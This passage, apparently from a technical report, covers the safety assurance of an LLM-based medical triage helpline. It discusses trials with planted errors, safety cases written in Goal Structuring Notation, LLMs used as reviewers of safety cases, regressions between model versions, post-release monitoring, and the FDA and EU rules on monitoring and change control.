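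The number of planted errors determines how precisely the trial can measure the nurses' catch rate. If nurses catch 180 out of 200, the true rate is probably between 85% and 94%. But planting 200 errors as rarely as they occur in service would require 400,000 conversations, or two years of the helpline's traffic.

A more practical approach is to plant errors at two rates. Planting 200 errors at a rate of one in every 50 conversations takes 10,000 conversations and about 330 hours of review. At one in every 200, it takes 40,000 conversations and about 1,330 hours. If nurses caught 85% of the errors at the higher rate and 75% at the lower one, the deployer should assume that they would catch fewer than 75% in service, where errors are a tenth as common as at the lower rate.

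Researchers should not plant errors in advice to real patients, but they can test reviewers safely by adding invented conversations to the reviewers' queue. To test the quality of advice to real patients, they can use a design like the one in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), which studied two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers there drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician on site examined and treated the same patient, and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check. Each patient thus had a doctor's care whatever the LLM suggested, and the researchers could see what its feedback had changed.

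Another useful method is Penda's "shadow mode", in which the software also ran for clinicians in the control group but recorded its alerts without showing them. This let Penda compare how often the two groups left serious problems uncorrected. A helpline could run its assistant this way alongside nurses before any caller sees a reply, though this wouldn't show how callers respond.

A trial like this probably wouldn't support the invented limit of 0.075% for misunderstandings, because about 4,000 simulated callers would all have to understand a correct instruction. If the trial found that even 1% misunderstood, the helpline would have 40 misses a year from that cause alone. It would then have to change the design, perhaps by asking callers to confirm that they are calling an ambulance, or propose and defend a different limit.

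### Where the alternative is no care

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, less than a tenth of the OECD average. In places with so few doctors, refusing to deploy an imperfect assistant may leave people with no professional advice. Wu and colleagues make this argument with a "Do Nothing" comparison, in which taking no action would have risked severe harm in 37% of their cases, more than following the advice of any model they tested.

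That comparison is less favourable to LLMs than it looks. In each case, a doctor had already decided to ask a specialist, so most of the patients probably needed something done. People without a doctor also usually do something, such as asking relatives, visiting a pharmacist or searching the internet. In the Oxford study, people who used their ordinary methods chose the right action about as often as those with an LLM. If the same were true of its callers, the helpline would bring little benefit, even in a place with no other service.

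That study used models from 2024 and took place in Britain, where people have a good public health website. Someone who has no such website in their own language might gain much more from an LLM, and a newer model might help everyone more. A trial could test this fairly cheaply by comparing the assistant with what people in a given place do now.

Advice also has to direct people to care they can get. Telling someone to call an ambulance is of little use where none will come, and the right instruction may be to get a lift to a particular clinic. The Penda results come from clinics with laboratories, pharmacies and an established programme for improving care, so they don't show what an LLM can do where these are missing.

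The case for deployment is strongest when a trial shows that people make better decisions with the assistant than without it, and when they can act on those decisions. If people have no alternative, a deployer could then reasonably accept a higher miss rate than it would in a city with a staffed nurse line, for the reasons given earlier in the dispute over fixed limits. Skipping the trial would be harder to justify, because people with no alternative would also have nobody to correct the assistant when it was wrong.

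## Building and judging the safety case

By now the invented helpline has a hazard analysis, response requirements, a design, test results and perhaps a trial with callers and nurses. Someone still has to decide whether all this shows the service is safe enough to open, and the safety case is the argument for that decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aerospace, nuclear and car companies have long used them, and leading AI companies now mention them in their safety policies.

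The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary prose of that length, a reader can easily lose track of which test supports which claim.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical notation for these arguments, represents them as a tree. A claim, which GSN calls a goal, goes in a rectangle. A strategy, which explains how smaller claims support a larger one, goes in a parallelogram. Evidence, such as a test report, goes in a circle at the bottom. Context boxes hold the definitions and conditions that apply to a claim. A hollow diamond under a claim means the author hasn't finished supporting it.

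In words, a short argument for the helpline might begin like this:

- **Claim:** Version 3.2 of the service misses at most 0.25% of emergencies.
- **Context:** The callers are adults writing in English about new symptoms, clinicians have approved a list of what counts as an emergency, and a nurse is on duty.
- **Strategy:** The service can miss an emergency in four ways, so the argument shows that each stays within its share of the ten misses allowed a year.

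Four smaller claims then need evidence of their own.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Miss rate that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice causes at most 0.1% | 2,995 test emergencies, all marked by clinicians, with no wrong advice | 0.1% |
| Late replies cause at most 0.05% | 5,990 timed replies at busy-hour load, none late | 0.05% |
| Misunderstandings cause at most 0.075% | A trial in which all 400 simulated callers understood the instruction | 0.75% |
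| Breakdowns cause at most 0.025% | Two years of hosting records, with four hours offline in total | 0.023%, if those years were typical |

The third row has the weakest evidence. Nobody in the trial misunderstood, but 400 callers are too few to rule out a misunderstanding rate ten times the limit. The last column adds up to about 0.92%, or 37 missed emergencies a year instead of 10. A manager who saw only that the service had passed all its tests would probably not notice this.

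The argument has two less obvious weaknesses. The method used to calculate the first three rates in the last column gives a rate that is too low up to 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be as high as 15%. To reduce that chance to 5% without raising the rates, the helpline would need more tests in each of those rows, for example 4,093 clean cases for wrong advice. The strategy may also be incomplete, because none of the four rows covers a caller who gives up halfway through the assistant's questions and so never gets an instruction.

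### The York safety argument

In their paper on voice-controlled driving, Feakins and colleagues present a GSN argument for real software and mark where it fails. Its top claim, G0, concerns an LLM-controlled feature within a particular vehicle architecture and a defined domain of use. To support G0, the argument has to cover the hazardous events the feature could cause. The researchers develop one of these, delayed steering (G1), and divide it by cause.

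| Branch | What the deployer has to show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| G2, value alignment | The developers chose a suitable model, evaluated it and added guardrails | Evaluation and fine-tuning (G2.6) and the safety monitor (G2.7) are incomplete |
| G3, delay | The hardware, the choice of model, and continuous testing and monitoring keep replies fast enough | Most of the models were too slow for safe steering |

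The alignment branch must first define alignment, because the term has several meanings in AI research. Choosing a model then means considering both its general behaviour and its behaviour in the car. The researchers say this approach to selection is still relatively untested.

G2.6 is incomplete because the models repeatedly chose wrong scripts in the experiment described earlier. Feakins and colleagues conclude that a deployer would have to fine-tune a model for the car, but they also cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data can have unintended effects. A car maker that fine-tuned a model to correct its lane changes would therefore have to repeat all its tests, including those for refusals. G2.7 is incomplete because it isn't clear how a monitor would work. To overrule a wrong lane change, it would need an independent way to determine what the driver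 had asked for.

Some failures don't fit the argument at all. The researchers count bad transcripts against the delay branch, but a bad transcript can make the car do the wrong thing without delay. Moving left when the driver asked for the right-hand lane isn't a delay either. Both failures need their own branches under G0. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a small part of the possible hazards, and they offer the argument as a pattern for others to extend.

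#### What the gaps mean for the person who signs

G0 is supported only if every branch beneath it is. An excellent result on delay can't make up for a missing monitor, so someone who signs G0 while G2.7 is still open is asserting something that nobody has shown. The GSN standard includes the question "What if I can't convince myself", which Feakins and colleagues consider particularly relevant here.

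A car maker in this position could change the design so that the safety claim no longer depends on the missing evidence. For example, the LLM could be limited to passing requests to a conventional driving system, which would carry them out only if its own sensors showed that it was safe and would steer on time whether or not the LLM replied. The car maker could also narrow the claim, for instance by restricting the feature to a test track with a trained driver at the controls. If neither option is acceptable, the signatory should refuse to sign. Writing "residual risk accepted" beside the diamond adds no evidence, and road users would bear the risk.

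### How much trust may rest on the model

Two groups of safety researchers have proposed ways to build safety cases for AI, and their proposals differ in how much a case may rely on the model's own good behaviour.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety argument that is balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument addresses safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects its technical, social and ethical parts in one traceable structure. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to risk. The BIG argument covers whole systems, whether they use narrow AI or a general-purpose model, including hazardous behaviour that comes from the model's own capabilities.

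The balanced part would affect the helpline's case. Suppose that one emergency in ten comes from someone who writes English as a second language, and that the service misses 1.6% of those emergencies and 0.1% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 0.25%, exactly at the limit, but a case that reported only that rate would not show that people writing in a second language face 16 times the risk that other callers do.

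*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the classical principle that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which it considers infeasible for machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, some of them conventional and thoroughly assured, that guard against its mistakes. Telling the model in plain text how to behave would be a weak guard, and according to Feakins and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby liken it to a fox guarding the henhouse. They call their approach the "dependability" view and contrast it with a "trustworthy" view, which tries to assure the AI component itself.

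In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think is needed. Habli and colleagues also insist on considering the whole system, but the two sides differ over the role of evidence about the model. The BIG argument uses this evidence to help support its top claim, while Bloomfield and Rushby would design the system to depend on it as little as possible.

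The earlier formula for a checker shows how reliable the guard must be. The helpline allows at most 0.1% of emergencies to be missed because of wrong advice. If the safety case assumes that the LLM is always wrong, the guard has to recognise 99.9% of emergencies by itself. If the deployer can show that the LLM misses at most 1% of emergencies, the guard only has to catch 90% of those misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is the better starting point where a conventional guard, such as a pressure valve, can detect the danger. They accept that some guards need AI, for example to perceive other vehicles, and therefore treat the two views as ends of a spectrum. The helpline is between the two. Users can report chest pain by pressing a button, without an LLM, but no simple guard will recognise 99.9% of emergencies, so the safety case has to rely partly on the model and justify how much.

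### How an assessor should read the case

Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage review that Tim Kelly devised and the GSN standard uses. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks that its structure is correct, then checks that it contains enough to be understood, and finally tries to defeat it. In a long document, the first stage can take so much effort that reviewers end up commenting on the presentation. Authors make this worse by assuming that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

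Before reading the argument, an assessor would do well to read only the top claim and write down what could make it false, so that the author's structure has less influence on what they look for. After that, four checks will probably catch the most serious problems in a case about an LLM.

1. **Compare each claim with its evidence, word by word.** "Callers understand the instruction" is wider than "400 paid volunteers understood it while sitting calmly at a computer". The assessor can ask the author to narrow the claim or collect more evidence.
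2. **Match the versions.** Every result should give the date, the exact model, its instructions and settings, and the version of the checker. If the case is about version 3.2 and the trial used 3.0, someone has to justify relying on the trial. "The changes were minor" is a claim and needs evidence too.
3. **Look for conditions that nobody has stated.** The tests may have assumed a fast connection, a caller who can see the screen, or a nurse who answers within five minutes. The assessor should add each condition to the context and ask what happens when it fails.
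4. **Follow up every counter-argument.** The assessor should look through incident reports, complaints, abandoned tests and objections from staff. If a nurse wrote in March that the assistant misread descriptions of strokes, the case should contain an answer to her.

GSN has an extension for recording two kinds of counter-argument, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log in which the assistant told someone with a stroke to sleep. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the person who wrote the assistant's instructions also wrote the 2,995 test messages, passing them may be weak evidence that the assistant can handle other people's wording. Undercutting defeaters are easier to miss because every result in the file can still be accurate.

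The assessor should also choose a few pieces of evidence at random and trace them back to the raw records. For the helpline, the assessor could read 50 of the conversations behind the 2,995 passes and mark them without seeing the original marks.

### The criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias

Critics object that asking a team to argue that its system is safe encourages the team to look for favourable evidence. Leveson, whose accident model is the basis of STPA, made this argument in 2011. She prefers that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

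The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the RAF's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who produced the aircraft's recent safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire and left many hazards unresolved. A deployer could likewise assume that an LLM is safe because it has already had millions of ordinary conversations.

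Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers can be biased whatever documents they write. Without a safety case, the belief that "it has always been fine" may never be written down where an outsider can challenge it. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more accessible, and he proposed calling them "risk cases".

Another reply is to build the search for faults into the method. In eliminative argumentation, the people writing the safety case list reasons to doubt each claim and gain confidence only by ruling them out. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) advocates deductive steps, in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are, even though this can require more evidence. In the helpline example, the step from four causes to the top claim is deductive only if the writers add a fifth statement, that no other cause exists. They would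 then have to defend that statement, and in doing so might well discover the callers who give up halfway.

These replies are convincing about how to write a better case, but they don't remove the incentive. A company in a hurry to launch can list only weak doubts and resolve them all in time. People who lose nothing if the launch is late should therefore do some of the search for counter-arguments. Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so separating the roles on paper isn't enough. The assessor needs time, access to the records and the power to say no.

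### LLMs as authors and reviewers of safety cases

Writing and checking hundreds of pages is slow, so engineers have begun to use LLMs for it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared LLM-generated hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with experienced engineers' work. She found the models promising as aids to documentation and traceability, but not as replacements for expertise. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify such uses by how autonomously the LLM works, how much its output matters and how easily people can observe what it produced. They warn against relying on the tools too much and against rejecting them without good reason.

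By those criteria, using an LLM to check that every claim has some supporting evidence is fairly safe, because an engineer can confirm each gap it reports. Letting it write the argument is riskier, because LLMs are good at producing confident, well-organised text, which can make a weak safety case look strong. An engineer who struggles to write the paragraph on misunderstandings may realise that the evidence isn't there, but an LLM can write that paragraph without difficulty.

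In a 2025 report, Graydon and Lehman at NASA examined proposals for using LLMs to produce or assess assurance arguments. Feakins and colleagues cite it among works that urge caution. According to *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025), one of the report's concerns is that the term "defeater" has come to mean hazards and failure conditions, which are different from flaws in logic, so a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

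"The radar might fail" is a hazard cause that the hazard analysis should already contain, and an LLM can suggest it without having followed the argument. "You tested the radar in dry weather, but the claim includes rain" identifies a flaw in the reasoning. If a tool lists dozens of hazard causes, the safety case may seem well examined even though nobody has looked for flaws in its reasoning.

#### The experiment with LLM reviewers

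Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, put them into prompts, and had four models review safety and other assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up, and some of their comments were too general to help an author. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

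The experiment scored reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review can do well on all three and still miss an important flaw, so an assessor would also want to know what share of planted flaws each model finds. Newer models may find more, and a deployer could test this by planting a mismatched version number, an overly broad claim and an unstated condition in its own documents.

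#### The experiment with generated counter-arguments

Rohlinger and colleagues worked with 172 counter-arguments that GPT-4 had generated in an earlier study. The counter-arguments concerned nine fragments of two industrial assurance cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each counter-argument was supposed to identify a flaw, its location and why it mattered. One of the better ones was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the beam.

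Two reviewers had rated each part from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable), and they often disagreed. On the reasons given for the cruise control flaws, they matched on 42 of 75, slightly less often than chance would predict. The best agreement on any part was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.442. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.)

The researchers then trained small classifiers to rate the counter-arguments automatically and reported an average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.84. That figure probably overstates their accuracy, because a rating appears to count as correct if it matches either reviewer's, and the reviewers disagreed on most of the test cases. The preferred classifier gave the top rating to 40 of the 42 reasons in the cruise control test. When compared with one reviewer at a time, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

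The samples were also small, as Rohlinger and colleagues acknowledge. Their results don't support letting software decide which objections to discard. They better support using LLMs to raise objections, because a bad objection takes only time to read. At 15 minutes each, an engineer could review all 172 in 43 hours, and finding one real single point of failure would probably justify that time. The engineer would still need to look for problems the LLM may have missed.

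### What to obtain from the model provider

The deployer's safety case depends partly on facts that only the model provider has. Adler and Klaes propose modular assurance cases, in which a manufacturer builds its argument on arguments from its suppliers. A provider might claim in its module that a model version will stay unchanged for two years, and include the assumptions and evidence behind that claim. The deployer could then use the claim to support its own.

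Most deployers should not expect to receive anything this complete. Feakins and colleagues leave open what obligations safety engineers and model providers have to each other. A safety case that an AI company has written for its own purposes may not help much either, because its top claim may be about a model enabling catastrophic harm rather than missed heart attacks. The helpline should ask for specific items and decide in advance what it will do if the provider refuses.

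| What to ask for | What it supports | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| An exact version name, a period in which it will not change, and notice before it is withdrawn | Every test result in the case | Use another provider or an open-weight model |
| Known failures in health conversations, including refusals | The hazard analysis | Assume that these failures occur and test for them |
| Evaluation results, with the questions, settings and marking method | Credit for the model's general ability | Give the results no weight and rely on private tests |
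| Any filters or instructions that the provider adds | The claim that the assistant will discuss an overdose | Test only through the same commercial service that callers will use |
| Records of outages and of the slowest replies | The claims about delay and breakdowns | Measure both, and design the fallback for a long outage |
| Prompt warning of faults that other customers report | The claim that known faults have been dealt with | State in the case that the deployer may be the last to know |
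| Access to confidential material for an independent assessor | Any claim that the deployer can't check | Remove the claim or support it in another way |

When a model's supplier refuses a request, the deployer usually has to do extra testing or make a narrower claim. Refusing to keep the model version fixed is the most serious, because callers may no longer be using the model that the helpline tested. This would be tolerable if the helpline had a guard that worked without the LLM, but it doesn't, so its deployer should prefer a slightly weaker model that it can freeze. With a checker that catches 90% of misses, a frozen model that misses 1% of emergencies just stays within the limit for wrong advice. An unfrozen model's miss rate is unknown today, even if it was 0.5% last month.

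## Keeping the claim true after release

The helpline's safety case covers version 3.2 of the service, used by the kinds of callers who wrote to it before release. The model provider may update or retire the model. Engineers may reword the assistant's instructions or replace a medical guideline it consults. Callers change too, for instance when a new illness spreads or a local surgery closes and sicker people start writing in. The miss rate could then rise without any change to the software, so the version records would not show it.

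### What changes between model versions

Companies often decide whether to upgrade by comparing overall test scores. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured changes on individual questions that those scores don't show. They put each of 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times per model, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

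| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
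| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Each upgrade made some answers worse, even when the average score rose. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that these models sometimes fail, so the shares of answers that got worse would probably be smaller for plainly described emergencies. None of the tests was about triage. Still, most of the helpline's misses come from doubtful messages, where answers are most likely to change.

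Suppose a new model cuts the number of emergencies the LLM misses from 100 a year to 80, by fixing 50 old misses and adding 30 new ones. The checker caught 90% of the old misses, so 10 a year reached callers. If it still catches 90% of the 50 that remain but only 60% of the 30 new ones, 17 a year will reach callers.

The drop in instruction-following scores from GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol came almost entirely from formatting. When the scoring ignored small layout differences, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A human reader might not notice such differences, but a helpline that rejects any output that doesn't exactly match one of its six approved messages could start sending callers the fallback message because of a stray asterisk.

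Engineers need to run each test message several times to find these changes. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open-weight models in which comparing single runs missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. There doesn't seem to be a measurement that could replace repeated runs by predicting which answers will get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for one. On a set of programming problems, one measure of how far the model's probabilities had shifted was fairly informative for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but almost useless for one between two Mistral versions.

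### A procedure for each kind of change

In the table below, the safety lead is the person who signs the safety case. That person shouldn't also be responsible for meeting launch dates.

| Change | What to freeze | What to retest | Who decides | When to withdraw the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider offers a new model | The old model, which stays in service | Everything, including the checker's catch rate | Safety lead, after an independent review | The old model's last day arrives and no successor has passed |
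| The provider changes the model without notice | Everything else | Past failures the same day, then everything | Safety lead | Past failures return and the old version is gone |
| Engineers edit the instructions or filters | The model and reference documents | Past failures and a new random sample | Safety lead, with a clinician | The edit causes misses and engineers can't reverse it |
| A guideline changes | A dated copy of the old one | Every case whose right answer it affects, and similar cases | Clinical lead | The assistant still gives advice that the new guideline calls dangerous |
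| Callers or their questions change | The software, while the team investigates | A sample of recent messages | Clinical and safety leads | Misses exceed the limit and nurses can't take the affected callers |

A clinician would need about 100 hours, at two minutes each, to mark the 2,995 cases that must be free of wrong advice, so the helpline can't repeat the test every time it edits a sentence. It could group edits into three or four releases a year. If a repair is urgent, it could send the affected kind of message straight to nurses until the full test is finished.

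Retirement is easier to plan for because AI companies publish the dates in advance. With six months' notice, the helpline could work through the following steps:

1. List the candidate models and run every past failure ten times on each.
2. Test the best candidate on new emergencies against the original limits for misses, false alarms and delay.
3. Measure how many of the candidate's own misses the checker catches.
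4. Run the candidate beside the live service for a month with its replies hidden.
5. Repeat the trial with callers if the replies read differently or arrive more slowly.
6. After the independent review, move 5% of callers to the new model and keep the old one ready.

If no candidate has passed by one month before the shutdown, the helpline should prepare to close the service. It can't hand every conversation to nurses, because 548 conversations a day at 12 minutes each would take them 110 hours a day. It might keep the page open with only the emergency signs, the ambulance advice and a telephone number. The helpline should write and rehearse this plan before it opens.

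Unannounced changes need a different safeguard. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect unexpected changes to a cloud supplier's model. Suppose the helpline sends 500 test emergencies each night and raises an alarm if the service misses five or more. If misses occur at random, a service with a 0.25% miss rate would cause about three false alarms a year. If an update raised the miss rate to 2%, the test would have a 97% chance of detecting it on the first night. Marking could be automatic, since clinicians can decide in advance which of the six messages is correct for each case. However, the nightly test would not detect problems caused by a change in the callers rather than the model.

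### How long a rise in misses can go unnoticed

Someone has to review real conversations to catch a rise in the miss rate that comes from the callers. The helpline receives about 77 emergencies a week. Suppose its miss rate rises from 0.25% to 2%, and clinicians review a random 5% of all conversations.

77 × 0.02 ≈ 1.5 misses a week

1.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.077 misses found a week

1 ÷ 0.077 ≈ 13 weeks until the first one, on average

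The wait would exceed 39 weeks about one time in 20. Reviewers see one conversation in 20, so about 20 misses will have happened by the time they find one. On the helpline's assumptions, two of those misses cause serious harm, which is twice the harm the service was supposed to cause in a year.

One miss is enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the rate has risen. At the permitted rate of 0.25%, reviewers would find a miss about once every two years, and there is a 12% chance that they would find one in any given 13 weeks.

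| Method | Misses found per week | Average wait for the first | Misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of conversations | 0.077 | 13 weeks | 20 |
| Random 20% | 0.31 | 3.2 weeks | 5 |
| The riskiest 5%, if they contain half of all misses | 0.77 | 1.3 weeks | 2 |
| Hospital records for 60% of callers, arriving two weeks late | 0.92 | 3.1 weeks | 5 |

Reviewing risky conversations finds misses ten times as fast as reviewing the same number at random. Either takes about six and a half hours a week at two minutes per conversation. The helpline might select callers who were told to stay at home after mentioning their chest, breathing or fainting, or who wrote again within a day. The figure of half is invented, and the helpline would have to check it. A rule like this never selects a miss that looks harmless in every respect, so part of the review should stay random.

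Hospital records can reveal misses that no one would suspect from reading the conversation, as they did in Sexton and colleagues' study of NHS 111. A clinician still has to read each case. The helpline also needs permission to link the records and should get it before release.

The team should set its alarm rule in advance. If it reviews the riskiest 5% and raises the alarm at two misses within four weeks, a service with a 2% miss rate would trigger the alarm in about 81% of four-week periods. A service with a 0.25% miss rate would trigger it in about 6%, or less than once a year. All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only 80%, the 13 weeks become 16.

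### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, which sets no policy, describes several kinds of monitoring. One is to repeat the pre-release tests at intervals and compare the results with the original thresholds, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Another is to have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs. Repeating the tests would catch a change in the model. Clinician review could also catch a change in the callers, although the calculation above suggests that a small random sample would do so slowly.

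The FDA also asks whether other software could supervise a device. According to Hall Render, the agency recognises that such supervisors would need evaluation too. A supervising LLM could read every conversation on the helpline. If it recognised 60% of the misses, it would find the first one after about a week. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the conversations that weren't emergencies, clinicians would have a manageable 38 extra cases to read each week.

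But the supervisor is also a model that its provider can change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied LLMs that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right, and Llama 3 got 21.8% wrong of those that Llama 3.1 had got right. With another prompt, such losses were much larger for nearly every family of models. A helpline should therefore never update the assistant and its supervisor at the same time. If the number of flagged conversations then jumped, it wouldn't know which update was responsible.

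The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release measures one version in one population and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar exchange for some devices, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

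Innolitics is right that a single study goes out of date. However, monitoring finds a miss only after a caller has received the wrong advice, and on the helpline, random review would overlook about 20 misses for each one it found. Relying on monitoring seems reasonable for doubts about rare phrasings, if it is fast and the service can be shut down the same day, but it would be a poor way to find out whether an assistant recognises a heart attack.

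Changes can come from the device company, from a model that keeps evolving, or from an outside developer. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering responses ranging from a note in the company's quality records to authorisation before the change. According to Covington, the agency also asks what contracts and technical controls could help device companies detect and respond to outside developers' updates. Lenz explains that existing rules require a company to verify its device again after a design change, but that a generative model's performance may drift without one.

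It isn't clear where this will lead. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. Congress may also act. A draft Senate bill would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, and its sponsor is taking comments until 1 December, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

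### Predetermined change control plans

American device companies can already ask for some changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is an optional part of an application to the FDA. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), and officials explained the policy in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). A plan has three parts:

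- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, in enough detail for someone to verify it.
- **Modification protocol:** how the company will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and install the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others.

The officials gave the example of software that highlights possible cancers on a live image. Its plan allowed retraining to make it faster, as long as its accuracy stayed above a set level. A retrained version that was 20% faster and just as accurate needed no new application. Using the software with a different dose of the imaging drug required a new application, because the plan didn't mention that change. A change described in the plan isn't covered if the company departs from the planned methods or the new version misses a pass mark.

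The FDA recommends limiting changes to a small number of specific ones that keep the device within its intended use. This suits a company that retrains its own model, but a deployer that rents an LLM can't describe how the next version will differ and has little to write in the protocol about data and retraining. The following assessments are judgements, since the FDA hasn't ruled on these cases.

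| Change to the invented helpline | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Rewording the assistant's questions within stated limits | Probably |
| Loading a new edition of a guideline | Probably, if callers and purpose stay the same |
| Moving to a later model that passes every original test | Possibly, but the deployer can specify only the tests |
| The provider replacing the model without notice | No, because the change reaches callers before any test |
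| Accepting messages about children | Probably not, because it widens the intended use |

The third row matters most. Innolitics has described a PCCP as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". On that view, the FDA could approve a demanding set of tests and let the helpline adopt any model that passed them. The agency would then need great confidence in the tests, because neither it nor the helpline would know what else had changed in the model. A plan would be easier to defend if the LLM could affect less, as in UpDoc, where the dosing logic is fixed.

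### Monitoring and reporting in the EU

The AI Act requires a company that puts a high-risk system on the market to have a written plan for monitoring it and to collect data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The company must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. It has to report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and within these limits after learning of it:

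- 15 days in general
- 10 days for a death
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement

The first report may be incomplete. The company must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. An organisation that uses someone else's high-risk system must also monitor it, report serious incidents to the supplier immediately, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

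In practice these duties take effect alongside the Act's other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the LLM in a triage service could well be such a change. Existing systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

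If the helpline is a medical device, its company must already report serious incidents under medical device law, without waiting until 2027. The time limits are similar, at 15 days, or 10 days for a death. For these devices, the AI Act's additional reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the company would report a missed heart attack under medical device law.

The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. A helpline that took 13 weeks to find its first miss could still report it on time, so meeting the deadlines is weak evidence that a company is monitoring well.

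The Act also has a rough counterpart to the American plans. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a change that the company foresaw and documented in the original assessment doesn't count as substantial. A deployer that rents its model would again struggle to foresee the provider's changes.

### Investigating an incident

Suppose a caller writes "feels like someone sitting on me", the assistant tells him to manage it at home, and his daughter complains nine days later. An engineer resends the message and gets the right advice. Closing the case then would be a mistake, because if the fault occurs in 3% of runs, even ten replays have a 74% chance of missing it.

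Randomness is only one reason a replay can differ. Xu and Wu cite a catalogue of causes that also includes unannounced updates, numerical rounding and expert routing, in which a model sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. The three GPT models they tested don't accept a temperature setting, so a deployer can't turn off the deliberate randomness. On the helpline, the guideline the assistant consulted may also have changed in those nine days, or the answer may have depended on something the caller had written earlier. If the provider has retired the model, nobody can run the replay.

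The log may therefore be the only reliable evidence. It should contain:

- the whole conversation, character for character, with any buttons the caller pressed
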